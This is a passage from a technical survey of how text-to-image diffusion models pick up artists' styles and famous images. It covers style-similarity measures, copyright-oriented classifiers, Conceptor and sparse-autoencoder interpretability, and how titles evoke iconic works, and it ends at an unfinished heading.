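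The nearest rival usually belonged to the same tradition, as Mantegna does for Raphael. Frochte attributes this to CSD's training, which he says separates artists but gives no special weight to separating those who paint alike. (He describes CSD as trained on WikiArt's artist labels. Somepalli and colleagues used LAION captions, but the explanation works for either.) CLIP and two other image networks had trouble with the same groups of artists.

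Goya was a frequent rival for another reason. His works form the tightest cluster in the collection, with a median similarity of 0.780, and works by many artists with looser clusters lie near it. The median for Mikhail Vrubel's works is 0.149. A similarity of 0.4 would be unusually high between two real Vrubels but unusually low between two real Goyas, so a single threshold can't suit both artists.

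In practice, researchers often average a picture's similarity to all of an artist's works, which reduced the number of negative gaps to 15. Frochte's repair is a correction called CSLS, which other researchers developed for matching words between languages. It lowers the scores of artists in crowded regions:

CSLS(x, A) = 2 · s(x, A) − r(x) − r(A)

- s(x, A) is the average similarity between picture x and the works of artist A.
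- r(x) is the average similarity between x and its 15 nearest neighbours in the whole collection.
- r(A) is the average of the same quantity over A's works.

Suppose a work by Delacroix has an average similarity of 0.37 to his other works and 0.45 to Goya's, and r(A) is 0.5 for Delacroix and 0.8 for Goya. Goya has the higher raw score, but Delacroix has the higher corrected score, at 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24 compared with 0.90 − 0.8 = 0.10 for Goya. These corrected scores leave out r(x) because it is the same for both artists.

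With CSLS, the number of negative gaps fell from 15 to 4. Frochte also measured how often a random pair of works by one artist scores higher than a random pair by two artists. This rose from 88.3 to 90.0 per cent, and to 90.5 per cent when CSD also received larger images. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. When the second pair came from an artist and the closest other artist available, the raw score was right only 69.6 per cent of the time, and the version with both changes 73.8 per cent. The correction removes much of the distortion from crowding, but similar painters remain hard to tell apart.

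The problem also grows with the number of artists, because each added artist may be harder to distinguish from one already included. In a public collection of 1,639 artists, 479 had negative gaps by the averaged score, and 298 still did after the correction.

Some newer generators barely respond to artists' names, so Su and colleagues left out FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Frochte tested FLUX.1-dev with 66 pictures per artist and counted how often CSD ranked the named artist first among the 91. The named artist ranked first for 56 per cent of the pictures for Tōshūsai Sharaku, a Japanese printmaker, and 53 per cent for Georges de La Tour, but for only one of the 66 for Van Gogh and none for Monet or Klimt.

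### Legal arguments as measurements

*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question from copyright law. American law does not protect an artist's style, but some legal scholars argue that it could protect a distinctive combination of choices. Courts comparing two works consider both the overall impression and the separate elements. The team built a measure of each to help judges and juries, without replacing them.

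For the overall impression, they collected about 91,000 works by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on WikiArt, and trained a classifier on 80 per cent of them. The classifier assigns a set of pictures to an artist only if it attributes at least half of them to that artist. It recognised 89.3 per cent of the artists from real works it had not trained on. The team takes this as evidence that most artists have their own style, though the classifier may also use an artist's favourite subjects.

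To examine the separate elements, a program tags each picture from a list of 260 descriptions and looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work. About 40 per cent of the artists often use "simple colors", for example, but only 15 per cent combine them with an impressionist style in the same works. Longer combinations may appear in only one artist's work. This method identified the right artist only 61.6 per cent of the time, but a court could check the tag combinations behind each result. The tags are partly subjective, and all three human raters agreed about a tag in only 51 per cent of cases.

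Moayeri and colleagues then requested paintings by title and artist from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney. On average, the classifier recognised 20.2 per cent of the artists in the generated pictures. When the prompts asked for unrelated scenes, such as a bottle in a forest in the style of Jeff Koons, the figure fell to 8 per cent. A title specifies an artist's typical subject, so the drop is another sign of how much content can affect an apparent match in style.

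They also propose a stricter test, "unprecedented similarity", which a model meets if its images resemble an artist's work more than any other human artist's work does. They find the artist whose works the classifier most often mistakes for the target's, remove that rival from the training data, train a new classifier and give it the rival's real works. For OpenJourney, the new classifier attributed the rival's works to the target in only three cases. Whenever the generated pictures were attributed to the target, they matched more strongly than the rival's works did. The result still depends on which artists are in the collection, because if a close rival is missing, the match will look more distinctive than it is.

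### Evidence for a style nobody requested

In all these studies the prompt named the artist. When the prompt does not, the evidence has to be stronger, because the suspicion usually begins with someone noticing a resemblance. For example, a user might suspect that the prompt "a fox in snow" produces images in the style of the illustrator from the previous section, who made 40 per cent of the pictures with that caption but was not named in any caption.

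The user needs comparison artists, including the illustrator's closest contemporaries, because a program that must choose among 372 artists will always rank one first, however weak the match. The user should compare the generated foxes with foxes by each artist, so that the content matches. To rule out a chance resemblance, the user should also choose the suspected artist before testing new pictures.

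Comparing the images with a baseline that lacks the suspected cue, here the snow, shows how much of the resemblance depends on it. If 70 of 100 foxes in snow were closest to the illustrator's work, but only 15 of 100 foxes in a meadow were, the snow would be a plausible cue. If both figures were 70, the style would be a more general default of the model. Su and colleagues made this kind of comparison for artists' names, generating each picture twice from the same starting noise, with and without the name in the prompt. For SDXL, the two versions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.57 with simple prompts and 0.74 with complex ones, so removing the name changed the picture less when the prompt was complex.

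Such a result would establish a resemblance and what triggers it, but it would not prove that the illustrator's pictures caused the resemblance. The model could have learned the same look from imitators, or from older artists the illustrator admired. An experiment by Frochte shows that the closest match may not be the artist whose work shaped the pictures. He trained a LoRA for FLUX.1-dev on Levitan's paintings, and by eye the results had Levitan's style. But CSD placed 55 of 60 generated pictures closer to Shishkin's works than to Levitan's, and the correction changed the result for only one of them.

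A low score is equally weak evidence that the training data didn't include an artist's works, as the dispute over Rutkowski's supposed removal illustrates.

Proving that an artist's works influenced a generated image requires evidence from the model's training. *Data attribution* methods estimate which training pictures influenced an output, but Su and colleagues point out that these methods require the researcher to know the training set and how the model learned from it. The most direct test is to train the model with and without the artist's works and compare the results. Ren and colleagues came close to this by adding an artist's paintings to a model trained on photographs.

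## Methods for finding hidden associations inside a model

Comparing finished pictures can show that the word "snow" brings out an illustrator's style, but only if someone already suspects that illustrator. Researchers have also searched the internal activity of image generators, partly hoping to find associations that nobody had thought to look for. Their methods differ in how much the researcher must already know and in whether the evidence is about the model itself or only about a reconstruction of what it draws.

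### Conceptor

Conceptor, the method with which Chefer and colleagues found "Monet" in a picture of a painter, expresses a concept as a weighted mixture of other words. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1. The method relies, as Matsuhira and colleagues' averaged nouns did, on the image network's ability to draw sensible pictures from embeddings that belong to no real text. It builds an artificial token, w\*, out of real ones:

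w\* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ, with n = 50 and no αᵢ below 0

Here wᵢ is the embedding of a vocabulary token and αᵢ is its weight. For the concept "a painter", the program finds the weights as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion draws 100 pictures of a painter.
2. A small network takes each token's embedding and returns a weight. Its last operation turns negative numbers into zero.
3. The program adds up the weighted embeddings of all candidate tokens. The sum, w_all, goes into the prompt "a photo of a …" as if it were a word.
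4. The program adds random noise to the 100 pictures, and Stable Diffusion estimates the noise with this prompt.
5. Training adjusts the small network to improve the estimate, for at most 500 steps, and leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged.
6. The 50 tokens with the largest weights make up w\*.

The training minimises two losses together:

L = L_rec + 0.001 · L_sparsity

L_rec = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

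L_sparsity = 1 − cos(w\*, w_all)

L_rec is the ordinary diffusion loss from the first section, where c is now the prompt that contains w_all. L_sparsity is zero when the top 50 tokens together point in the same direction as the full sum, so it discourages mixtures that depend on thousands of tiny weights. To save time, the team considered only the 5,000 tokens most similar, by CLIP's measure, to the average of the 100 pictures.

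Fifty tokens are still too many to explain one picture, so the program redraws the picture from the same starting noise with one token left out. If the CLIP similarity between the new and old pictures is above 95, the program removes that token permanently. It repeats this until it can remove no more tokens, which often leaves only two or three.

Chefer and colleagues decomposed 188 concepts, including professions, emotions, everyday nouns and elaborate prompts such as "elegance on a plate". Some of the mixtures follow appearance more than meaning. A snake was "twisted" plus "gecko", a camel got the texture and colour of its skin from "cashmere", and sweet peppers got their shape from "fingers". Lowering the weight of "stork" in a picture of a building crane changed the shape of the machine, even though no bird was visible.

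Other mixtures consist of famous examples. The mixture for "president" contained Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon, Lincoln, Clinton and Washington. One picture of a president mixed features of two of them, and removing "Trump" made the man resemble Obama. The mixture for "professor" included "nerdy", which controlled the baldness, the glasses, the suit and the library in the background. "Nerdy" is a connotation in the sense used here, since none of those features is part of being a professor. For "painter", the team decomposed 100 pictures and found at least one famous artist's name in 67 of them. Removing the names replaced the painting in the picture with a different one or sometimes left no painting.

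The table compares pictures generated from w\* with those generated from the original prompt, averaged over all concepts. The right-hand column uses FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of pictures.

| Method | CLIP similarity to the original picture (higher is better) | FID, all concepts together (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 9.8 |
| Principal components | 83.0 | 19.8 |
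| k-means clusters | 82.5 | 21.3 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 80.0 | 21.6 |
| PEZ (searches for a prompt made of real tokens) | 79.1 | 18.2 |
| One caption from the captioning model BLIP-2 | 78.7 | 23.7 |
| Words from many BLIP-2 captions, weighted by frequency | 66.3 | 46.6 |

Two sets of Stable Diffusion's pictures of the same concepts differ by 7.1 in FID, so Conceptor's score of 9.8 is close to the best possible. The three statistical methods in the upper half of the table split the image network's activity into unnamed components that the team could make little sense of. In 160 responses from people who saw pictures of a concept with three descriptions, 70 per cent preferred Conceptor's list, 26.9 per cent BLIP-2's caption and 3.1 per cent PEZ's prompt.

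The lists are also fairly stable. With new sets of 100 pictures, about eight of the top ten tokens recurred for concrete concepts and about seven for abstract ones. Between 51 and 58 per cent of the full list of 50 tokens recurred.

### What removing "Monet" shows

Chefer and colleagues removed "Monet" from w\*, which they had trained themselves, not from the process by which Stable Diffusion turns the word "painter" into a picture. Even if w\* needs "Monet" to reproduce the model's pictures of painters, Stable Diffusion may not use "Monet" to make them.

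The team's results suggest that the two routes can differ. The artificial token's embedding differs from the original word's, and the model estimated the noise in new pictures of the same concept better with the artificial token than with the word. The vocabulary also has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so many different mixtures produce exactly the same w\*. The small network and the sparsity loss select one of them fairly consistently, which makes the procedure repeatable but does not show that the model combines the same ingredients.

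A token can also have a different effect in a mixture than it has on its own. Alone, "link" makes Stable Diffusion draw Link, the video game character, but in the mixture for "bridge", it adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture. CLIP preselects the candidates by their similarity to the pictures, so painters' names are more likely to be selected when the pictures contain paintings.

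The experiment shows that most of Stable Diffusion's pictures of painters contain something that "Monet", or another famous name, helps to reproduce. To test whether the model relies on Monet when it responds to the prompt "a painter", researchers would have to keep that prompt and change the model, for instance by removing its ability to imitate Monet. If the paintings in the pictures then changed more than they did after an unrelated style was removed, the model would depend on its ability to imitate Monet to produce them.

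This matters most for tokens with no visible effect. The list for "journalist" included "refugee" and "jews", which Chefer and colleagues present as a bias that may not be visible in the images. The only evidence for such a token is its weight, which may be a by-product of the fitting process.

Conceptor is also limited to what a single token can name. The illustrator of the foxes in the earlier examples has no token and is not named in any caption, so at best the method would approximate the style with better-known artists.

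### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* starts from an image network's internal numbers rather than from words. At each layer, the network represents each region of the picture as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder learns to rewrite the whole list as a sum of a few *features* from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature will have one recognisable meaning.

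Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied this to SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. In slightly simplified notation, their autoencoder computes

s = TopK( W(h − b) + a )

h′ = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₘfₘ + b

- h is the list of numbers for one region.
- s holds the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.
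- fᵢ is the direction of feature i, a list as long as h.
- W, a and b are weights that the autoencoder learns together with the features.
- h′ is the reconstruction of h.

Training makes h′ as close to h as possible. It uses no labels, so nobody has to decide in advance what the features should be. The team ran SDXL Turbo on 1.5 million prompts and recorded what its transformer blocks (groups of layers that take in the prompt) added to each region of the picture. With 256 regions per picture, this gave 384 million lists of numbers per block. Of the 11 blocks, the team chose the four that affected the picture most and trained a separate autoencoder with 5,120 features for each.

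One of their examples begins with a prompt for "a cinematic shot" of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue. The team ranked features by their average strength over the picture to see which ones mattered, and feature 2727 was among the top nine in a block called up.0.1. They mapped where in the picture it was active, compared this with other pictures in which it was strong, and concluded that it represents illumination. The prompt doesn't mention light, and they suppose that the feature has to do with "a cinematic shot". If so, the feature is an internal trace of the model's association between that phrase and lighting.

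To find out what the feature does, they changed its strength while the picture was forming:

Δ′ = Δ + β · s₂₇₂₇ · f₂₇₂₇

Δ is what the block would normally add to a region. With β = 6 the picture became lighter, and with β = −6 it became more shadowy. Several features in this block had opposite effects like these, such as one that shifted colours towards orange or blue. The formula makes these opposites less surprising, because β = −1 would already cancel the feature, while β = −6 subtracts it six times over. The dark picture therefore shows the effect of a large negative amount of the feature, not just its absence.

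The blocks had different roles. Features in up.0.1 mostly changed colour, texture and lighting without altering the rest of the picture. Features in down.2.1 affected composition and whole objects. For example, turning down its feature 4539, "professor sloth", removed the sloth's face, which looked like 3D animation. A third block added local details, and the role of the fourth remained unclear. The researchers named the features themselves by looking at examples.

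In a larger test, Surkov and colleagues used 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig, and moved features from one picture of a pair into the other. For eight of the nine kinds of edit (all but deleting an object), this produced more of the intended change for a given amount of disturbance than moving single neurons or copying the block's whole activity. The style block supplied most of the useful features for edits of colour, material, background and style. However, the second prompt defined what the program looked for, so this test shows only that features can carry a style that somebody has specified.

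Features from SDXL Turbo also worked in the ordinary SDXL model without retraining, but guidance caused a complication. When the team added feature 4977, "tiger texture", to both of the estimates that guidance combines, the texture did not appear even at double strength. The guidance formula from the section on defaults explains why. Suppose the feature shifts each estimate by δ:

- added to both estimates, it shifts the result by wδ + (1 − w)δ = δ;
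- added only to the estimate with the prompt, by wδ;
- added to that estimate and subtracted from the other, by wδ − (1 − w)δ = (2w − 1)δ.

At w = 3, these are one, three and five times δ. The second version made the texture visible, and the third worked best.

### Features in larger diffusion transformers

Most newer generators use a transformer instead of SDXL's type of image network. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Schnell. At first, over 99 per cent of the features were almost never active, because the model's activity varies mainly along a few dozen directions and the autoencoder concentrated on those. After the team rescaled the activity so that all directions varied equally, fewer than 30 per cent were inactive.

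Shabalin and colleagues also automated the naming of features. They gave the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash the pictures in which a feature was strongest, with the active regions marked in blue, and had it describe what they had in common. They then scored each description by having Gemini judge whether it fitted further pictures. Features scored better than single neurons, though the researchers caution that the procedure may focus on simple properties such as colour.

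One feature represented anime style. Adding it changed pictures from the prompt "A cartoon" but not those from "A person". Features generally worked only when the prompt was already related to them, and subtracting one removed small details at most. This limits their use for testing associations, because anime style may still have influenced a picture that stays the same when the anime feature is subtracted.

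The team compared the autoencoder with ITDA, which uses actual samples of the model's activity as its dictionary. The two methods had similar automated scores, but the autoencoder's features more often represented objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA's more often represented colours, textures and regions. ITDA may therefore be better for finding styles.

Reading thousands of descriptions is laborious even when a program writes them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, made features searchable without names. For each feature, their program collects the 64 picture patches that activate it most, each from a different picture, and averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model that matches images and texts as CLIP does. The user types a description, and the program returns the feature whose average lies closest to the text. A search for "red dress" tends to return features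 for dresses, so it works better to subtract one text from another:

query = t("red dress") − t("dress")

Here t is the text's embedding. The method was tested on 1,000 cases covering colours, materials, patterns and similar attributes. Across three generators, adding a single feature found this way gave an average of 69 to 82 per cent of the improvement from copying the full difference between two pictures, with each average taken over 15 autoencoders. The best autoencoder reached 86 per cent. These figures may be too high, because SigLIP 2 was used to select the feature, choose the best strength for each case and score the result. Single features could also suppress a style, though not always completely.

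Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders and found that an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a useful dictionary. One autoencoder explained 99.97 per cent of the variation in the model's activity while using only 1.5 per cent of its features. They also distinguish what activates a feature from what it does. A feature that is active on red fabric may also change the background when added, so the images that activate a feature are not enough to establish its effect.

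The time at which a feature acts can matter too. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded the activity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during denoising. Much of the activity at one point simply carries over from the point before, so they subtracted whatever a linear formula could predict:

rᵢ = hᵢ − (Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

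The autoencoder trained on these remainders explained 31 per cent of the variation in what was new at each point, compared with 18 per cent for one trained on the raw activity, but it explained less of the raw activity (47 per cent compared with 58). When the team switched the prompt partway through a picture, the features that changed most showed when the switch had happened. The same technique might show whether an unrequested style is present from the first rough layout or appears with the late textures.

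Researchers can also apply the autoencoder to the text encoder, as *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) does to steer Stable Diffusion. Shabalin and colleagues argue that features found in the text encoder are less likely to show what the image network uses. But the text encoder is the right place to look for answers to questions such as whether OpenAI's CLIP supplied Rutkowski's style.

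El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, gave up discovery altogether. They listed the concepts in advance, such as hair colours, poses and places, and assigned each one its own group of numbers. Their program then learned from about 1,500 prompts how these groups combine into Stable Diffusion 3.5's text embeddings. It changed hair colour correctly in all of the more than 50 pictures they checked, including combinations missing from its training, but sometimes altered other parts of the picture too. Every feature has a known meaning, and for the same reason the method cannot reveal an association that is not on the list. (Developers can also use sparse features to erase a concept, as in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026); a later section deals with erasure.)

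### Concepts that models draw too often or too rarely

An active feature doesn't show whether the model draws something more often than its training pictures would justify. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this by placing the autoencoder outside the generator. They took 10,000 pictures with captions from LAION-5B and had four generators draw a new picture from each caption. DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, then analysed the real and generated pictures, and a sparse autoencoder split its output into 32,000 features, which the team calls concepts. For each concept k they calculated

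δ(k) = σ( average strength in generated pictures − average strength in real pictures )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a concept that is equally strong in both sets scores 0.5. The team called a concept suppressed if it scored below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scored above 0.9. Both thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky all exaggerated wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Suppression was the more common error in all four models. Some suppression was specific to one model (only Kandinsky failed to draw a pan), but the team found no clear case of a concept that only one model exaggerated.

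The studies of clocks lacked this comparison. The real and generated pictures share their captions, so a surplus of palm trees in the generated ones cannot come from people requesting palm trees more often. The model's default is therefore stronger than the association in the data, as the calculation with guidance predicted for features distinctive of a caption. Bohacek and colleagues did not vary the guidance, though, so its contribution is unknown. They found that concepts rare in real pictures tended to have the largest errors, which fits the earlier point that a rare feature has little effect on the training loss.

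The δ values of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated strongly (0.82), although the versions have different text encoders. The δ values of version 1.5 correlated less strongly with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Shared errors could come from similar training data or a similar image network, and these two causes cannot be separated using this comparison.

A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with DPO stayed closer to the real pictures than the untuned version did, so preference tuning doesn't have to pull a model away from its data. But the measure combines all 32,000 concepts, so a single new default would hardly affect it.

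The method can only find what DINOv2 detects. Like many image networks, DINOv2 was trained partly on recoloured and blurred copies of pictures, so it may well miss palettes and brushwork. Bohacek and colleagues mostly report examples involving objects, backgrounds and shadows.

### Where a style enters the network

Other researchers start from a known style and look for the part of the network responsible for it. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) introduced causal tracing for Stable Diffusion and found that the first layer of the CLIP text encoder was decisive. Basu and colleagues later found no such decisive layer in SDXL or DeepFloyd, so they turned to the prompt-swapping experiment described in the section on artists' names.

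In SDXL, three layers starting at number 45 of 70 controlled style, while five layers starting at number 15 controlled objects. Five people checked 132 pairs of pictures, and in 92.58 per cent of their judgements the chosen layers had changed the intended attribute. If Basu and colleagues counted the layers in the order in which SDXL runs them, these starting points match the beginnings of the blocks that Surkov and colleagues identified with style and with composition, and two quite different methods would agree.

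In DeepFloyd, by contrast, the layers that controlled an association depended on the prompt. Layers starting at layer 6 controlled who appeared as the British monarch, and those starting at layer 12 controlled who appeared as the president of the United States.

We can learn little about the data behind a style from where a model stores it. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on pictures from Midjourney, and its style layers were the same as those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues infer that a style's location depends more on a network's architecture than on its training pictures.

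They then examined single neurons. For a style such as Van Gogh's, they compared each neuron's activity on prompts with and without the style and switched off the neurons whose activity differed most. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the relevant layers removed the style. Switching off more removed it more thoroughly but also made the pictures worse, presumably because those neurons also serve other purposes.

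*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) repeated the search on a newer type of network, PixArt-α. Four transformer blocks were enough to account for the styles of about 80 per cent of the artists tested. Picasso's style typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. The study judged success with CSD scores. Frochte showed that the thresholds for these scores suit some artists better than others, so part of the variation between artists may come from the measure.

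All these experiments alter the parts of the network that respond to a style named in the prompt. They show where the name takes effect, which may not be where the network stores the information needed to produce that style. The prompt-swapping experiment cannot be used for a style that appears by default, because the prompt contains no style name to remove.

### Searching without a suspect

The unnamed illustrator is a useful test of what each approach could discover unaided. Suppose the illustrator gives every shadow a violet edge, and the prompt "a fox in snow" produces images with this look.

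| Approach | What the researcher must supply | What it could reveal about the foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | A concept to draw | Names of better-known artists with a similar look |
| Sparse autoencoder in the image network | A large set of prompts | A feature for violet-edged shadows, if the autoencoder learned one |
| Text search over such features | A description of the look | The same feature, but only for someone who has noticed the violet edges |
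| Comparison with real pictures | Captioned pictures from the training data | That the look is more common than in the data, if the analysing network registers it |
| Autoencoder with predefined concepts | A list of concepts | Nothing, unless violet edges are on the list |
| Prompt swapping in chosen layers | The artist's name | Nothing |

Only the sparse autoencoder and the comparison with real pictures could find the violet edges without a hint, and a person or another model would still have to recognise them in the results. Automated searches for prompts that expose social bias, covered in a later section, have a similar limit. An autoencoder may also miss the look or split it over several features, and Bohacek and colleagues note that ordinary autoencoders can learn quite different sets of features from different random starting points. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that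 no association exists.

A search could adapt the ranking that Surkov and colleagues used for their pairs of prompts. They calculated each feature's share of the total feature strength in one picture and subtracted its share in the other. Applied to 100 pictures of foxes in snow and 100 of foxes in a meadow, this method would rank features for snow itself highest, so the researcher would have to look further down the list for anything else. The researcher could then subtract a candidate feature while keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. If the violet edges disappeared but the fox and the snow remained, the feature would be part of how the model produces the look. The researcher would need to subtract just enough to cancel the feature, because subtracting more can create other effects. Connecting the look with a particular illustrator would still require the comparisons described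 in the previous section.

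## Pictures evoked by titles and by the language of a prompt

The prompt "The Dark Side of the Moon" typically produces a prism and a rainbow instead of a view of the Moon. Both come from the cover of Pink Floyd's 1973 album, although the prompt doesn't mention the band. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) calls such a link between a phrase and a well-known image *multimodal iconicity*. The language or alphabet of a prompt can also add features that its words don't describe. For example, a prompt in Finnish may produce a forest.

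Captions for posters of the album presumably give its title without mentioning a prism, so a model has to learn the connection from the images. Merchandise probably helps. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic searched LAION's data for Van Gogh's "The Starry Night" and, after removing near-identical copies, still found mugs, T-shirts, posters and tote bags with its swirling sky. As with Getty's watermark, such variety may teach a model the motif separately from any single picture.

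### Recognition and reuse

To measure how often titles have this effect, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic took 767 titles from Wikidata, a public database of facts. 374 belong to works with one standard image (paintings, album covers and photographs) and 393 to films, series and other moving images. Each work had Wikipedia articles in more than 20 languages, and about half came from North America. The prompts were the titles alone, without artists' names. A program removed titles that contain proper names, such as "Mona Lisa", though some remained, including "Napoleon Crossing the Alps".

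Five models drew ten pictures from each title. Three scores describe the results:

CRA = recognised pictures / 10

VR = average share of reused patches in the recognised pictures

CRT = CRA × (1 − VR)

- CRA measures recognition. A picture counts as recognised if its CLIP similarity to a reference picture is above 0.7. For a still work, the reference is its standard image on Wikipedia. For a film or series, it is the most similar of up to 50 images from a Google search.
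- VR measures visual reuse. A program cuts each recognised picture into 16 patches and compares them with patches of the reference, using the image network DINOv3. A patch counts as reused if its similarity to any reference patch is above 0.6, wherever in the picture the two are.
- CRT, the combined score, is high when the pictures evoke the work without repeating much of it.

"Nighthawks", Edward Hopper's painting of a late-night diner, shows how the scores work. All ten pictures from SDXL and all ten from Google's Imagen 4 evoked the painting, so both models have a CRA of 1. But SDXL reused about 13 of the 16 patches on average, and Imagen 4 only about 2. SDXL's combined score is therefore 1 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.19, while Imagen 4's is 1 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.88. Flux Schnell's combined score is 0 because none of its pictures evoked the painting. Imagen 4 also scored 0 for "Pillars of Creation",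 a famous photograph of a nebula, but in that case because practically every patch matched the original.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic checked the scores against people's judgements of 1,000 generated pictures, each shown beside the original. The recognition score agreed with the majority of three raters 91 per cent of the time. Always answering "recognised" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, since most of the pairs were matches. The visual reuse score had a correlation of 0.71 with the raters' scores, but only 0.35 for pictures with a middling amount of reuse, where copying is hardest to tell from reinterpretation.

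### Results by model

| Model | Still: recognition | Still: reuse | Still: combined | Moving: recognition | Moving: reuse | Moving: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 0.623 | 0.281 | 0.448 | 0.816 | 0.212 | 0.643 |
| SDXL | 0.572 | 0.254 | 0.426 | 0.684 | 0.191 | 0.553 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.535 | 0.165 | 0.447 | 0.875 | 0.281 | 0.629 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.489 | 0.263 | 0.361 | 0.867 | 0.289 | 0.617 |
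| Flux Schnell | 0.401 | 0.108 | 0.358 | 0.679 | 0.245 | 0.512 |

The recognition figures match the study's counts of recognised works (233 of 374 still works for Imagen 4 and 150 for Flux Schnell), so they are best read as shares of titles rather than pictures. Films and series score higher partly because a generated picture could match any of several reference images.

For still works, Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3 have almost the same combined score, because Imagen 4 evoked more works and Stable Diffusion 3 copied less. None of the models often redrew a work recognisably without copying much of it. Only 12 to 27 per cent of the recognised works had a combined score above 0.8.

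Differences in training data may not explain all of this. The study used a guidance strength of 7.5 for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 but 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3, and stronger guidance may favour a famous composition. Imagen 4 may also have received more than the title, because Google's system rewrites prompts before generating images, as Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*.

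### Reworded titles

If a model associates a picture with the exact wording of its title, changing a word should weaken the association. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic had a language model replace one word in each title with a synonym, such as "The Shriek" for "The Scream". In another test, they had a vision-language model describe the original picture without naming it, then used the description as the prompt.

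Most of the references disappeared when the title was reworded. Of the still works that each model had evoked from the original title, between 11.5 per cent (Stable Diffusion 3) and 31.3 per cent (Imagen 4) still appeared with a synonym, and between 12.5 and 35.2 per cent with a description, with the same models lowest and highest. The range for films and series with descriptions was higher, at 25 to 46 per cent. The researchers emphasise that models often reproduce iconic images despite altered wording, but by their own counts the models usually did not.

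The synonyms test for an unstated association better than the description does. "The Shriek" does not mention a bridge or a red sky, so if a picture has both, the model must have drawn on something it learned about the painting. The description mentions the bridge, the open mouth and the red and orange waves in the sky, so a model could produce a similar picture by following it, without any link to Munch.

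The original titles raise the same problem because some of them describe the picture, as "Lady with an Ermine" does but the album title "The Dark Side of the Moon" does not. Models may therefore have produced some of the recognised paintings by following the ordinary meaning of the title.

### Which titles evoke their works

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also looked for features that predict recognition in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model's exact training set is not public, so they used LAION-400M, a smaller public dataset, instead. For still works, recognition correlated most strongly with the year of creation (−0.63, meaning older works were recognised better) and with how much the title differed from its nearest neighbours among the captions (0.50). The correlation with the number of related pictures in the dataset was much weaker (0.16). For films and series, a distinctive title was the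 best predictor (0.44), and age hardly mattered.

About half of the still works are albums, all fairly recent, so the effect of age may partly be a difference between paintings and album covers. A distinctive title helps because captions containing a common phrase mostly accompany other pictures. "Wish You Were Here", "A Night at the Opera" and "The Kiss" are common in the captions but almost never evoked the works, since similar phrases also accompany postcards, opera houses and kissing couples.

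A model may be able to draw a work even if the work's title doesn't evoke it. In Somepalli and colleagues' test of the same model, Klimt's name alone was enough to evoke "The Kiss", so if the title here refers to his painting, his name was a far better prompt for it.

### Cultural knowledge or copying

A generated picture is recognisable as a reference to an album cover only if it repeats something from the cover. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic therefore object to treating every resemblance as unwanted memorisation. They want models to keep cultural references without reproducing the originals, and warn that measures against copying, such as removing duplicates from the training data, may also erase the references. In line with this preference, their combined score rises with recognition and falls with reuse.

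The score separates clear cases well. SDXL's "Nighthawks" is much closer to a copy than Imagen 4's, although both are recognisable. But a new drawing of a prism and a rainbow could have few matching patches and still reuse the central idea of Pink Floyd's cover. Courts would have to decide whether that is lawful, and the answer would also depend on whether the original is still in copyright, which the score does not take into account.

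It also counts a literal reading as a failure. For the prompt "House of Cards", SDXL's pictures evoked the television series and scored 0.95, while Flux Schnell's did not and scored 0. But SDXL's pictures would be wrong for someone who wanted a house made of playing cards. About 6 per cent of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from Stable Diffusion users, contain one of the 767 titles, but some of those users surely meant the ordinary phrase. Whether an association counts as knowledge or as a mistake depends on what the user meant, which the title alone doesn't make clear.

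### Famous photographs

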